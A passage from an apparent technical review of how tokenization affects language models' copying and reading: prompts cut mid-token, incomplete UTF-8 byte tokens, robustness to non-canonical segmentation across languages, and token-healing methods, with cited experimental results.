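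The source text does seem to have some effect that accuracy doesn't show. The cut lowered the log probability that Qwen3-32B gave the correct token by 9.59 in Chinese translation and by 7.49 in copying. With token-aligned prompts, the correct token almost certainly had a higher probability in copying than in translation, since accuracy was much higher. If so, the source text made the correct token at least eight times as likely after the cut as it was in translation. That increase was usually too small to make it the most probable token.

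These errors could come from attention heads that fail to find the right place in the source, or from a learned tendency not to predict the next token. If the heads found nothing at all, the source should hardly have raised that token's probability. The increase suggests that the heads retrieve some information from the source, though it could also come from the model's general knowledge of which words are in the context. The experiment did not vary how the source was tokenized, so it cannot separate the two possible causes of the errors.

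### Larger models do no better

In model families with several sizes, Xu and colleagues found that larger models lost at least as much accuracy and probability as smaller ones, although language models usually make fewer mistakes as they grow.

They suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits text. After (␣process, in), such a model gives "g" a lower probability as the next token than a smaller model does. On this account, training that improves a model's predictions of ordinary text also makes it worse at finishing a broken token.

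The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The explanation fits the OLMo 2 measurements by Hayase and colleagues, where the larger model assigned slightly less probability to non-canonical tokens. But among the Llama models in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, the share of fully canonical samples rose from 1B to 3B, then fell at 8B. Neither study ran the more direct test of measuring both canonical preference and accuracy after a cut in models of different sizes.

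Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the main results, also had the largest drop in probability in all three kinds of text. It comes from a different family than most of the others and has its own tokenizer, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of size than a comparison within one family. The result also does not show what happens in the largest commercial models, which have far more than 32 billion parameters.

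In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2026) studied another kind of sensitivity to tokens, which affects how a model reads complete code rather than how it continues a cut prompt. They tested nine code models and found that minor formatting changes could substantially change a model's behaviour, even in models with more than 30 billion parameters. They trace the problem to the model's earliest representations of its input, where the tokens do not follow the boundaries of the programming language's grammar.

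## Token boundaries that fall inside a character

When a prompt ends inside a token, the model usually fails because it needs a non-canonical token to continue. In Japanese, Korean, Russian and many other languages, a copy can also fail even when every token is canonical, because some tokens begin or end partway through a character.

### From characters to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, and 98.5% of websites use an encoding called UTF-8 to do so, according to Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*. Unaccented English letters, digits, spaces and common punctuation marks take one byte each, while most other characters take two to four. In this table, each byte is a two-digit hexadecimal number:

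| Character | Bytes | Bit pattern |
|---|---|---|
| a | 61 | 0xxxxxxx |
| д (Russian "d") | D0 B4 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| ミ (Japanese "mi") | E3 83 9F | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| 💕 | F0 9F 92 95 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |

In UTF-8, the first byte of a character determines how many bytes the character has, and every later byte starts with the bits 10. The byte 9F is therefore not a valid character on its own, and E3 83 needs one more byte to form a character.

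A byte-level BPE tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges adjacent pairs that occur often. These merges can cross the boundary between characters. The bytes E3 83 begin 64 Japanese characters, including ミ, so the pair is very common in Japanese text. If a merge appends it to the characters サー, the new token ends after the first two bytes of a three-byte character.

The string "サーミ能" shows the result. It comes from Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. Its four characters take 12 bytes, and its canonical tokenization has two tokens:

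- サー and the bytes E3 83
- the byte 9F and 能

The boundary splits the bytes of ミ between two tokens. Jang and colleagues call such tokens *incomplete tokens* and the leftover bytes *stray bytes*. A prompt that stops after ミ looks complete on a screen, but it ends inside the second token.

### How common incomplete tokens are

Jang and colleagues counted between 1,222 and 2,956 incomplete tokens in each of five vocabularies, or about 1% of the entries. Some are there because BPE keeps the parts of a merge in the vocabulary after making the merge. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), this is apparently the origin of many fragments that rarely occur in training data. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (Didenko, 2026) describes a token in the vocabulary of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, that consists of a space and the byte D0. The tokenizer needs it to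 build many Cyrillic letters with a space in front.

A tokenizer that builds three-byte characters by merging two items at a time needs some tokens that are pieces of a single character. Tokens that mix whole and partial characters, like the two in "サーミ能", are avoidable. In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, Land and Arnett (2025) counted 874 such mixed tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, including one that joins the last byte of a character to two line breaks.

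One such merge can lead to many more. When Land and Arnett trained a 64,000-token vocabulary on Thai, a few early merges attached the bytes E0 B8, which begin many Thai letters, to the preceding letter. Later merges built on those tokens, and as a result 42,831 tokens, about two thirds of the vocabulary, combined whole characters with partial ones.

Other tokenizers use *byte fallback*. Their ordinary tokens contain only whole characters, and they spell characters missing from the vocabulary with single-byte tokens. A rare character still becomes several tokens, but the tokenizer never merges its bytes with those of a neighbouring character. Firestone and colleagues list Llama 2, early Mistral models and Gemma 1 to 3 in this group. Llama 3, Qwen and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 use byte-level tokenizers.

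### Pairs that training never put together

An incomplete token can only appear next to tokens that supply its missing bytes, so it has fewer possible neighbours than other tokens. The bytes of its incomplete character can also be part of unrelated characters, so its meaning depends on its neighbour. Jang and colleagues suspected that this makes incomplete tokens unreliable next to unfamiliar neighbours.

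To test this, they paired a token that ends in stray bytes with one that begins with the bytes that complete the character. They chose pairs that combined scripts from different languages, since such text is unlikely to occur in training, and called them *improbable bigrams*. They kept only pairs that passed the round-trip test of decoding and re-encoding, so every phrase was canonical, at least on its own.

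Under-trained "glitch" tokens, which a model has rarely seen and often can't repeat, could produce the same failures. To exclude them, Jang and colleagues used the models' token vectors to estimate how well trained each token was, and kept only incomplete tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary. For each pair, they also built a control from two complete tokens that ranked slightly lower on this estimate, so the comparison if anything favoured the incomplete tokens.

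The models had to repeat each phrase in answer to several prompts, such as one that asked what the phrase meant and another that asked whether the model knew it. The preprint used three prompts, and the version Jang and colleagues published in 2025 used four. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model failed on every prompt.

The five models, all instruction-tuned and from 2024, failed at the following rates on up to 100 phrases each. The preprint's figures are in brackets.

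| Model | Incomplete pairs | Complete-token controls | Same phrases as the incomplete pairs, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% (43%) | 0% (0%) | 5% (3%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% (38%) | 0% (2%) | 12% (14%) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% (73%) | 1% (0%) | 1% (1%) |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% (79%) | 20% (26%) | 50% (52%) |
| Command-R | 49% (56%) | 8% (9%) | 55% (57%) |

A fourth prompt gives a model another chance to succeed, so adding one could only lower these rates. Llama 3.1's rate rose, so the phrases or the other prompts must also have changed. The pattern is the same in both versions.

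The gap between incomplete pairs and controls is large for every model. But the controls match the incomplete tokens only in how well trained the tokens are. They don't necessarily mix the same scripts, so part of the gap could come from how unusual the text is.

### When the canonical segmentation is the worse one

The last column of the table addresses that objection by using the same text. Jang and colleagues split each phrase between characters, encoded the parts separately and joined the resulting tokens. For example, "サーミ能" became サー, ミ and 能, with no stray bytes.

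With this change, failures fell by about 90% for Llama 3.1, by almost two thirds for Qwen2.5 and to one percentage point for Mistral-Nemo. Exaone improved by about a third, though it also had trouble with the controls. By the reasoning that applies to a forced cut, copying should have become harder, because the tokenizer never produces the new sequence from the whole phrase, and the sequence is longer, so the model has more tokens to get right.

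A token sequence can therefore be hard to copy for two reasons. It may depart from the canonical form, which makes the token "n" unlikely after "␣ba". It may also be canonical but contain an improbable bigram, such as the two tokens of "サーミ能", which the model has probably never seen side by side. The round-trip test detects only the first problem.

These failures also don't fit the explanation that induction heads fail to find a match. The source and the copy can use the same two tokens here, so a head that repeats tokens should be able to copy them. Perhaps the incomplete token makes some familiar continuation so likely that it outweighs the one the head promotes. This is a guess, because Jang and colleagues did not examine the models' internal computations. Their experiment also changed both the tokens the model read and, probably, the tokens it wrote, so the improvement could come from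 either change.

Command-R is the exception. All 100 of its phrases contained Hebrew characters, and 81 combined Hebrew with Korean. Splitting those 81 between characters made copying worse. Jang and colleagues checked whether the combination of languages caused this by testing 38 Hebrew-Korean pairs on Llama 3.1, where splitting between characters reduced failures from 32 to 20.

That makes the language pair an unlikely cause, though this check is less controlled than the main experiment. The better-trained half of Llama's vocabulary has no tokens for Hebrew characters, so these pairs must include less-trained tokens, which may be why 20 of the 38 still failed. Jang and colleagues suggest that Command-R's tokens may have been trained differently because its vocabulary is about twice the size of the others, but they did not test this.

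The test phrases were also deliberately improbable, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary Japanese or Korean, where incomplete tokens mostly appear next to tokens that commonly accompany them. The risk is higher for names and codes that mix scripts.

### Evidence from newer models

There appears to be no direct replication on models released since 2024. The closest work is on glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for tokens that a model could not repeat, spell or count the letters of, and replaced each with another segmentation of the same bytes. They tested ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Five of the models copied text containing these tokens correctly 39.5% of the time on average before the replacement and 65.7% after.

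So the canonical segmentation can still be the worse one for copying in models from 2026. However, splitting a bad token into smaller pieces does not always repair it. Tang and colleagues worked on single bad tokens, and their method tries several replacements for each and keeps the one that works best. In three of the models, this repaired 85% to 89% of the bad tokens, while splitting every bad token into characters or bytes, within the same length limit, repaired only about a third.

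In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how models handle a cut inside a character. They gave each model the start of a sentence, ending partway through the bytes of a Chinese, Japanese or Korean character, and checked whether the model supplied the remaining bytes. The context did not contain the answer, so this was not a copying task. Sometimes another character would also have made sense.

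In tests by Moon and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B produced fully valid UTF-8 89.8% of the time but completed the intended character only 0.5% of the time. Gemma 3 4B never completed it, and Llama 3.2 3B did so 1% of the time. Older models did much better. Llama 2 7B completed it 33.1% of the time, and Mistral 7B 23.3%. A model with only 355 million parameters, which the researchers trained themselves, reached 47.8%.

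They attribute this to practice, because their own model has a vocabulary of just 8,000 tokens and often had to spell characters byte by byte in training. In absolute terms, single bytes are not rare in newer training data. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates that each of the usable non-English bytes appeared as a separate token 10 to 100 million times per trillion tokens of Qwen3.8's training data. But these bytes came mostly from characters that the model's vocabulary lacks.

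The prompt boundary problem offers a more specific reason. Moon and colleagues chose characters missing from their own small vocabulary, but many of these probably have their own token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. If a prompt ends after the first bytes of such a character, the continuation must be non-canonical, as with "␣ba". Moon and colleagues group Gemma 3 with the byte-level models, but Firestone and colleagues classify it as byte-fallback. If Firestone and colleagues are right, Gemma 3's score of zero suggests that vocabulary size matters more than tokenizer type.

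When the small model made an error, it often defaulted to one particular byte. In all 43 tests that gave it the first byte of a four-byte character it had not been trained on, it wrote 💕, the only four-byte character in its training data.

### Broken characters in the output

A model can also write bytes that form no character. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with a token that is not valid UTF-8 can generate invalid text, because the model can output that token by itself. This applies to byte-fallback tokenizers too, since some of their single-byte tokens are not valid UTF-8. The theorem does not show how often this happens, which depends on the model.

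A program can also garble a correct copy when displaying it. Many programs display a reply as it arrives and decode each token separately. If the model writes "サーミ能" in its two canonical tokens, such a program shows サー, then one or more replacement characters (�) where ミ should be, then 能. Decoding both tokens together gives the right text. Firestone and colleagues traced this bug through several widely used programs for running language models. The usual fix is to hold back the last bytes until they complete a character. Checking the token IDs can show whether a � in a copy came from the model or from the display program.

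Programs that restrict what a model may write have a similar weakness. SynCode, which forces output to follow a grammar, originally checked characters and crashed in all 100 tests that required an emoji. After Firestone and colleagues made it check bytes, it never crashed, and the model picked the right emoji 62% of the time. A constraint on bytes can guarantee valid characters but, as Moon and colleagues point out, not the correct ones. A constraint for copying has to include the bytes of the source span.

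### Merges that respect characters

Tokenizer designers can prevent mixed tokens with one extra rule. Land and Arnett allow merges only within a single character, from left to right, or between pieces that each consist of whole characters. For ミ, the tokenizer may join E3 to 83 and then add 9F. It may not join サー to E3 83, because E3 83 is an incomplete character. The tokenizer can then split "サーミ能" only between characters, so the kind of segmentation that Jang and colleagues had to build by hand becomes canonical.

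The rule barely changes the number of tokens needed to encode a text. With GPT-4o's pretokenization pattern, Land and Arnett's monolingual vocabularies for 12 languages used 0.280 tokens per character with the rule and 0.282 without it. The average number of tokens they counted as mixing whole and partial characters fell from 5,193 to 183. They write that the rule eliminates mixed tokens, so the remaining 183 may be pieces of single characters, which the rule permits.

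They also propose replacing bytes altogether with their SCRIPT encoding, which represents each character by two starting tokens, one for a block of related characters and one for the position within it. With the merge rule, no mixed tokens remained. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) uses a different encoding for some scripts, which guarantees that no common Chinese, Japanese or Korean character splits into more than two pieces.

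Land and Arnett did not train a language model on any of these vocabularies, so the effect on copying is unmeasured. The merge rule also would not protect every character. A byte-based tokenizer still has to split the rarest ones into several tokens, and Firestone and colleagues' theorem still applies to it.

Removing incomplete tokens from an existing tokenizer is harder, because other tokens depend on them. Without the token for a space and D0, the GPT-OSS tokenizer could no longer build many Cyrillic letters in the usual way. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges behind the bad tokens of Qwen3.8-27B, they repaired 41% of those tokens but broke 6.5% of the good ones, and the total number of bad tokens rose.

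## Reading an unusual segmentation is easier than writing one

Splitting phrases such as "サーミ能" between characters gives a model token sequences that the tokenizer never produces, yet it helped most of the models that Jang and colleagues tested. When a prompt stops inside a token, however, models usually fail to continue the copy. Both cases involve non-canonical sequences, but in the first the unusual tokens are already in the text the model reads, while in the second the model has to write one next.

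Training makes a model unlikely to write "n" after (␣, b, a), but it doesn't teach the model to misread (␣, b, a, n), because that sequence never appears as input during training. The model has to interpret it using what it learned from similar sequences, such as rare words and misspellings, and how well this works has to be measured.

### English benchmarks with the input broken up

Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the questions from 20 English benchmarks, segmented in two unusual ways. One split the text into single characters. The other split each canonical token at random, with every possible split equally likely. For "␣ban" in the invented vocabulary, each of the four segmentations would have a probability of one quarter.

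The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters | Characters, multiple choice only | Characters, short answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

The averages overstate the weaker models' robustness, because guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its original score, but only 19% of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen kept 95% of its margin on the same questions, so guessing does not explain its robustness.

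Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout to produce segmentations of many different lengths, and scores tended to fall as the text was split into more tokens.

All three models handled unusual segmentation better when they wrote a short answer than when they picked an option. They were told to give only the answer to multiple-choice questions, but they could reason first on maths problems. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reasoning first helps because the model writes in canonical tokens, which gives it some normally segmented text to build on.

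They report that the models consistently wrote canonical tokens however the input was segmented, but give no count. Other work has found occasional exceptions. In the word-replacement trials by Ayoobi and colleagues, for instance, models sometimes wrote "HIV" as (H, IV).

Finer pieces can even help. When text was split into single characters, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Grouping digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. But splitting text into single characters doesn't help with every task about letters. It lowered the same model's score by 15.3 points on CUTE, a benchmark that includes manipulating the letters of words.

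### Repeating a word and spotting a misspelling

Zheng and colleagues tested word repetition on 500 common English words, which comes closer than benchmark scores do to measuring whether a model can reproduce what it has read. The prompt gave one worked example in ordinary tokens, then a word such as "revelation" split into single-character tokens for the model to repeat. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned version got 92.0%. The gap is six words, too few to show a real difference.

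Here the model copies a source with an unusual segmentation, but the task doesn't test verbatim copying because the instruction was "Repeat each word directly, while correcting any typos." A model that mistook "revelation" for a garbled word and repaired it would get full marks.

Models can often make such repairs. Kaplan and colleagues found that in 66% of cases, Llama2-7B's internal vector for a word with a typo matched the intended word in at least one layer. So a correct answer on the repetition test doesn't show that the model identified every letter. Someone copying an invoice number needs every character, and the model can't infer them from a familiar word. Even with common words that they were allowed to correct, the models failed 8% to 9% of the time.

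In the second test, the models had to choose which of two words was misspelled. One was a misspelling in canonical tokens, such as "farme", and the other was a correctly spelled word split into single characters. After ten worked examples, the base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%. Guessing would give 50%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recognize a word in unusual pieces but treat it as misspelled. A plausible reason is that a common word in small pieces is normally a sign of a typo in training text. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a typo usually breaks a word into several tokens, because few misspelled words have a token of their own.

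The test does not fully support the explanation, because Zheng and colleagues report no score for the same question with both words in canonical tokens. Part of the failure could come from the format or from general weakness at spelling. They also describe both results as random, but if there was one question per word, guessing would reach 55.8% in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, so the instruction-tuned model may have had a slight ability to tell the two words apart.

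### Why base models break down

The two versions of Llama repeated words equally well, but base models do much worse when they write freely after oddly split text. Zheng and colleagues compared successive training stages of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, on everyday requests split into single characters. They scored spelling as the share of words in the reply that were among the 10,000 most common in English.

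No base model scored above 0.317. When a user who liked having guests asked for a recipe, one base model replied about "haviin gauests at your hoome". It had evidently read the request correctly, but its reply was full of errors. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests paired with good replies.

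Zheng and colleagues base their explanation on the misspelling test. A base model continues a text in the same style, so if the text looks full of typos, the model adds more. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write fluent replies to all kinds of requests, so it doesn't imitate the apparent typos.

To find out which part of the training matters, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-1B in several ways and tested each result on requests in single characters:

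| Change to the fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|
| None | coherent replies, spelling score 0.786 |
| The model also learns to predict the request | still coherent |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replace the chat markers | still coherent |
| No labels or markers between request and reply | incoherent, spelling score 0.07 |
| Chat markers stay, but one continuous text supplies both parts | incoherent, spelling score 0.18 |

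The model needs both a marker between the two parts and training examples in which they are separate turns. Labels alone don't help, since the base models in the earlier comparison also had "Question" and "Answer" labels. Fine-tuning apparently teaches the model that the text after the marker need not resemble the text before it. This result comes from one small model and one dataset, though, and larger models may learn the separation in other ways.

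Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, traced the ability to read unusual segmentations back to pretraining. At successive stages of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining, they compared the vector at the end of a programming prompt in canonical tokens with the vector for the same prompt split into other tokens. The average difference shrank as pretraining progressed in every layer they examined except the last. The same happened when they added typos instead of changing the segmentation. This fits the word-repetition result, where the base model did as well as the tuned one.

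The model's success at programming problems with oddly split prompts then rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning. But its success with canonical prompts rose at the same stage, so it may simply have become better at programming. Jain and colleagues say the reason for the parallel rise is unclear.

Whether fine-tuning makes a model more robust can depend on how the training text is segmented. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, report that random segmentations reduced the accuracy of a canonically trained one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. When they fine-tuned such a model on varied segmentations of questions about the letters in words, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions.

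They also tried changing only the prompt. They gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten worked examples before each question about letters. Splitting the question into small pieces lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 72.3%. Splitting the examples into unusual pieces as well raised it to 80.7%. On six general benchmarks, splitting the question lowered accuracy less, and splitting the examples usually helped only a little.

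### Other languages

English may be the easiest case because it makes up a large share of most vocabularies and training data, and spaces separate its words. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages with three instruction-tuned models. They used two short-answer tasks and four multiple-choice tasks, and changed the segmentation of the whole user prompt, including the answer options. For the random condition, they averaged results over five draws from all valid segmentations.

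The losses are relative to each model's canonical score. MLQA is a question-answering task in which the model extracts the answer from a passage.

| Model | Random, all six tasks | Characters, all six tasks | Random, MLQA | Characters, MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% | 24.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% | 12.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% | 14.7% | 15.7% |

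Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. In English it lost 12.3% with random splits and 20.6% with single characters, and its losses across the 27 languages were about twice as large. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but results within the new study show the same pattern. On school science questions, Qwen3-8B stayed close to its canonical accuracy in English however fine the segmentation, but its accuracy fell considerably in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. The 2025 result therefore holds for a strong model reading English. It probably also holds for some other well-supported languages, since Qwen lost only two to four points on two Chinese benchmarks in Zheng and colleagues' own tests.

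MLQA is the closest of the six tasks to copying, because the answer is a span of the passage. A model can fail by choosing the wrong span or by copying the right one incorrectly, and the scores don't distinguish between these errors. But they do show that an unusual segmentation of the source can substantially reduce how often a model returns the correct words.

Llama and Qwen lost more on short answers than on multiple choice, the reverse of the English result. Guessing explains some of this, since it keeps multiple-choice scores from falling as far as short-answer scores can. But Gemma lost more on multiple choice when the text was split into single characters.

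Ghosh and Jyothi attribute the differences between languages largely to fragmentation, the number of tokens the tokenizer normally needs per word, but their evidence is thin. They tested whether, within each language, random splitting hurt performance more on questions that were more fragmented. The association was clear in English and fairly strong in Chinese, but close to zero in Basque and Italian.

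They also left several languages out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has only about a dozen valid segmentations in Qwen's vocabulary, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ in Gemma's. In the seven such languages with published scores, Qwen lost about 9% of its accuracy on the science questions when the text was split into single characters, compared with 16% in the main set. So a small loss can mean that a model reads unusual segmentations well, or only that the new segmentation barely differs from the usual one.

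Splitting tokens makes a prompt longer, which could be part of the problem. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with unusual segmentations within about 5% of the canonical length. English accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.9%, and Hungarian from 78.9% to 71.1%. They write that the gap largely persists, but the average loss in this test over the 24 languages they list is about 2.8 points, less than half of Qwen3-8B's loss with random segmentation on the same benchmark. A segmentation of nearly the same length probably also moves fewer boundaries, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of length and boundary changes.

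Larger models were better at reading randomly segmented text. On MLQA, the loss from random segmentation was 14.6% for Qwen3 4B, 12.0% for Qwen3 8B and 10.8% for Qwen3 14B. On a set of maths problems, the loss fell from 21.1% to 16.2%. However, larger models did no better than smaller ones at forced cuts.

Further training on varied segmentations helped less here than in the experiments by Steger and colleagues. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, with up to 30 versions of each. In the best case, accuracy averaged over the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% with random segmentation, but it also rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokens. The relative loss hardly changed, so the model had improved at answering the questions but not noticeably at reading unusual tokens. The training may have been too light to do more, since it used only 1,116 original questions,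 compared with 10,000 for Steger and colleagues.

### Copying from an oddly split source

Suppose a program encodes a source in two pieces, so that "␣ban" enters the context as (␣, b, a, n). If the copy starts at a token boundary, the model only has to recognize the word and can then write it as the single token "␣ban", which training has made the more likely form. A capable instruction-tuned model should usually manage this with familiar English words.

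Induction heads could have the opposite effect, because they would promote the source's first piece, the space, instead of "␣ban". A model that follows them writes the word in the source's pieces, which still gives the correct text. Chatzi and colleagues saw models reuse their own unusual splits in this way, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that models answered oddly split requests in canonical tokens. The marker between request and reply may explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

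Models can fail to recognize a word when it is split in certain ways. Llama2-7B, for example, misread "advanced" when it was split as (advance, d). Busigin and Pinter could predict such failures from the vectors in the model's early layers, before it had written anything. Given one well-recognized and one badly recognized word in natural text, their classifier correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time. They left out the middle 60% of words, which made the task easier, and they tested only words that have a token of their own, which excludes most surnames and all serial numbers.

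An instruction-tuned model may also treat an unusual segmentation as a typo and write the word that seems intended. This is harmless when the source is a correctly spelled common word, but it could introduce an error when the source contains a misspelling that the copy has to keep, or a rare name one letter away from a common word. The fluency that keeps these models coherent after odd input would then make the copy less accurate. No published test seems to measure how often this happens.

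A program that joins separately encoded pieces should therefore keep the join away from the point where the model starts writing. A template that inserts a document into a prompt may break a token at each edge of the document, but a good model can usually still understand the text. If the same break falls at the end of the prompt, the model has to write the rest of the broken token.

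## Token healing

When a prompt ends partway through a token, the model has to continue from a fragment. *Token healing* removes the fragment from the prompt and makes the model generate it again along with the text that follows. Scott Lundberg and Marco Tulio Ribeiro described the method in May 2023 as a feature of the Guidance library.

### The algorithm

1. Encode the prompt.
2. Remove the last token and keep a note of its text, r.
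3. Run the model on the remaining tokens and set the probability of every next token that does not begin with r to zero.
4. Choose the next token from those that are left.
5. Generate the rest without restrictions.

The removed token always passes the test in step 3, so the model has at least one token to choose from. If r does not begin any longer token, the removed token returns and healing changes nothing. According to Guidance, though, about 70% of the 10,000 most common tokens in the vocabulary of StableLM, an open model, are prefixes of longer tokens.

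Lundberg and Ribeiro's main example is a prompt that ends with the start of a link, `<a href="http:`. Its last two tokens are "http" and ":", but StableLM's tokenizer puts "://" into a single token in a complete web address. The model therefore continued with a space, which gave the broken address "http: //www.google.com". When they sampled at random, one of five continuations was a valid address, compared with all five when the prompt stopped before the colon.

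Healing removes the final ":" from the prompt and allows any token that begins with a colon, including "://". The model then wrote a valid address. When the prompt ended in "http", healing made "https" available again, and four of ten sampled links used it.

In another example, a small copying task, the prompt was `An example ["like this"] and another example [`. Without healing, StableLM wrote `like this]` and omitted the quotation marks, because its vocabulary has a single token for a space, a bracket and a quotation mark. With healing, it wrote `"like this"]`, as in the source.

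### How far to back up

Removing one token may not be enough. Suppose that, in the training text for the invented vocabulary, the next word is "␣ban" 90 times, "␣bad" 10 times and "␣fan" 100 times. If the prompt ends in "␣ba", the next letter should be "n" 90% of the time. Healing removes the token "a" and allows either "a" or "an" after the tokens "␣" and "b". But "␣" followed by "b" occurs in training only as part of "␣bad", so the model chooses "a" again and then writes "d".

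Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, removed more text. Their version keeps removing text from the end of the prompt as long as some token in the vocabulary begins with everything removed, and the next token must then begin with that text. In the example, it removes "␣ba", and only "␣ban" qualifies. This finds the likely word but rules out "␣bad", which has no token of its own. They acknowledge that a more accurate version would also have to search over sequences of smaller tokens.

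Character matching allows those smaller tokens. Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion*, developed it independently of Lundberg and Ribeiro. It removes a fixed number of tokens, three by default, and then accepts a token in either of two cases:

- The token begins with all of the removed text.
- The removed text begins with the token.

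After each choice, the program removes the matched characters and repeats the test on the rest. When none remain, the model generates freely. For "␣ba", the first token can be "␣ban" or "␣", and after "␣" the model has to write "b" and then "a".

This allows both words but gets their probabilities wrong. The token "␣" begins both "␣fan" and "␣bad", so its probability is 55%, while that of "␣ban" is 45%. Most of that 55% comes from "␣fan", but once the model has chosen "␣", the matching rule forces it to continue with "ba". As a result, "d" follows 55% of the time instead of 10%.

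| Method | Next letter is n | Next letter is d |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 90% | 10% |
| No healing | 0% | 100% |
| Remove one token | 0% | 100% |
| Remove as much as one token can cover | 100% | 0% |
| Character matching, three tokens removed | 45% | 55% |

These figures assume a model that fits the training text perfectly and has nothing to copy. If "␣ban" appeared in the context, the model would give it a higher probability and character matching would do better.

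In *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) criticize character matching for this kind of bias. They also show that it can force the model into a non-canonical sequence, because the only token that still matches may be one that the tokenizer would have merged with the token before it. They suggest letting the model write freely and discarding every output that does not match the removed text. In the invented example, this would leave the right mixture of 90 "␣ban" to 10 "␣bad" but discard half of the outputs. When the removed text is improbable, it would discard nearly all of them.

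### Where it is available

Token healing needs access to the model's probabilities for every possible next token, so Guidance's *Token healing* lists support only for models run through llama.cpp or Hugging Face's Transformers library. Guidance turns healing on by default for Transformers models.

Hugging Face's *Generation* describes the configuration object that controls generation in the Transformers library. A code contribution added a `token_healing` setting to this object. The setting is off by default, and when turned on it replaces the last tokens of the prompt with a longer extension before generation starts.

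Someone using a model through a service that returns only text can do something similar by hand. They can shorten the prompt to an earlier boundary, such as the end of the previous English word, and check that the output begins with the letters they removed.

Healing takes little extra time. Athiwaratkun and colleagues store the vocabulary as a tree of characters to quickly find the tokens that match the removed text. In their tests, character matching added 3 to 7 milliseconds on average, on top of the time the model needs to generate the removed tokens again.

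### Results on the copying task

Xu and colleagues applied one-token healing to their repeat-after-me prompts, which end inside a token of the text to copy. The table gives the share of correct continuations:

| Text | Model | Prompt shortened to a token boundary | Prompt ends inside a token | Same prompt with healing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen3-32B | 93.92% | 15.36% | 99.08% |
| Chinese | Hunyuan-4B | 94.00% | 16.36% | 97.90% |
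| German | Qwen3-32B | 89.45% | 16.43% | 83.16% |
| German | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.39% | 27.08% | 84.99% |
| German | OLMo 2 7B | 85.18% | 22.41% | 83.70% |
| German | Mistral Nemo | 88.99% | 17.83% | 90.70% |
| Code | Qwen3-32B | 88.48% | 5.05% | 94.09% |
| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.23% | 5.20% | 99.65% |
| Code | OLMo 2 7B | 99.28% | 6.65% | 99.13% |
| Code | Mistral Nemo | 99.76% | 4.96% | 99.57% |

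(For OLMo 2 on code, the paper's appendix compares healing with the model's German scores, apparently by mistake. The first two figures here come from the main results.)

Healing removes most of the damage in every row. It can beat the shortened prompt because it forces the model to begin with the right characters, which the shortened prompt does not. If healing always returned to the right boundary, it should never do worse than the shortened prompt. In German it did worse for three of the four models, so it must sometimes have stopped at the wrong place.

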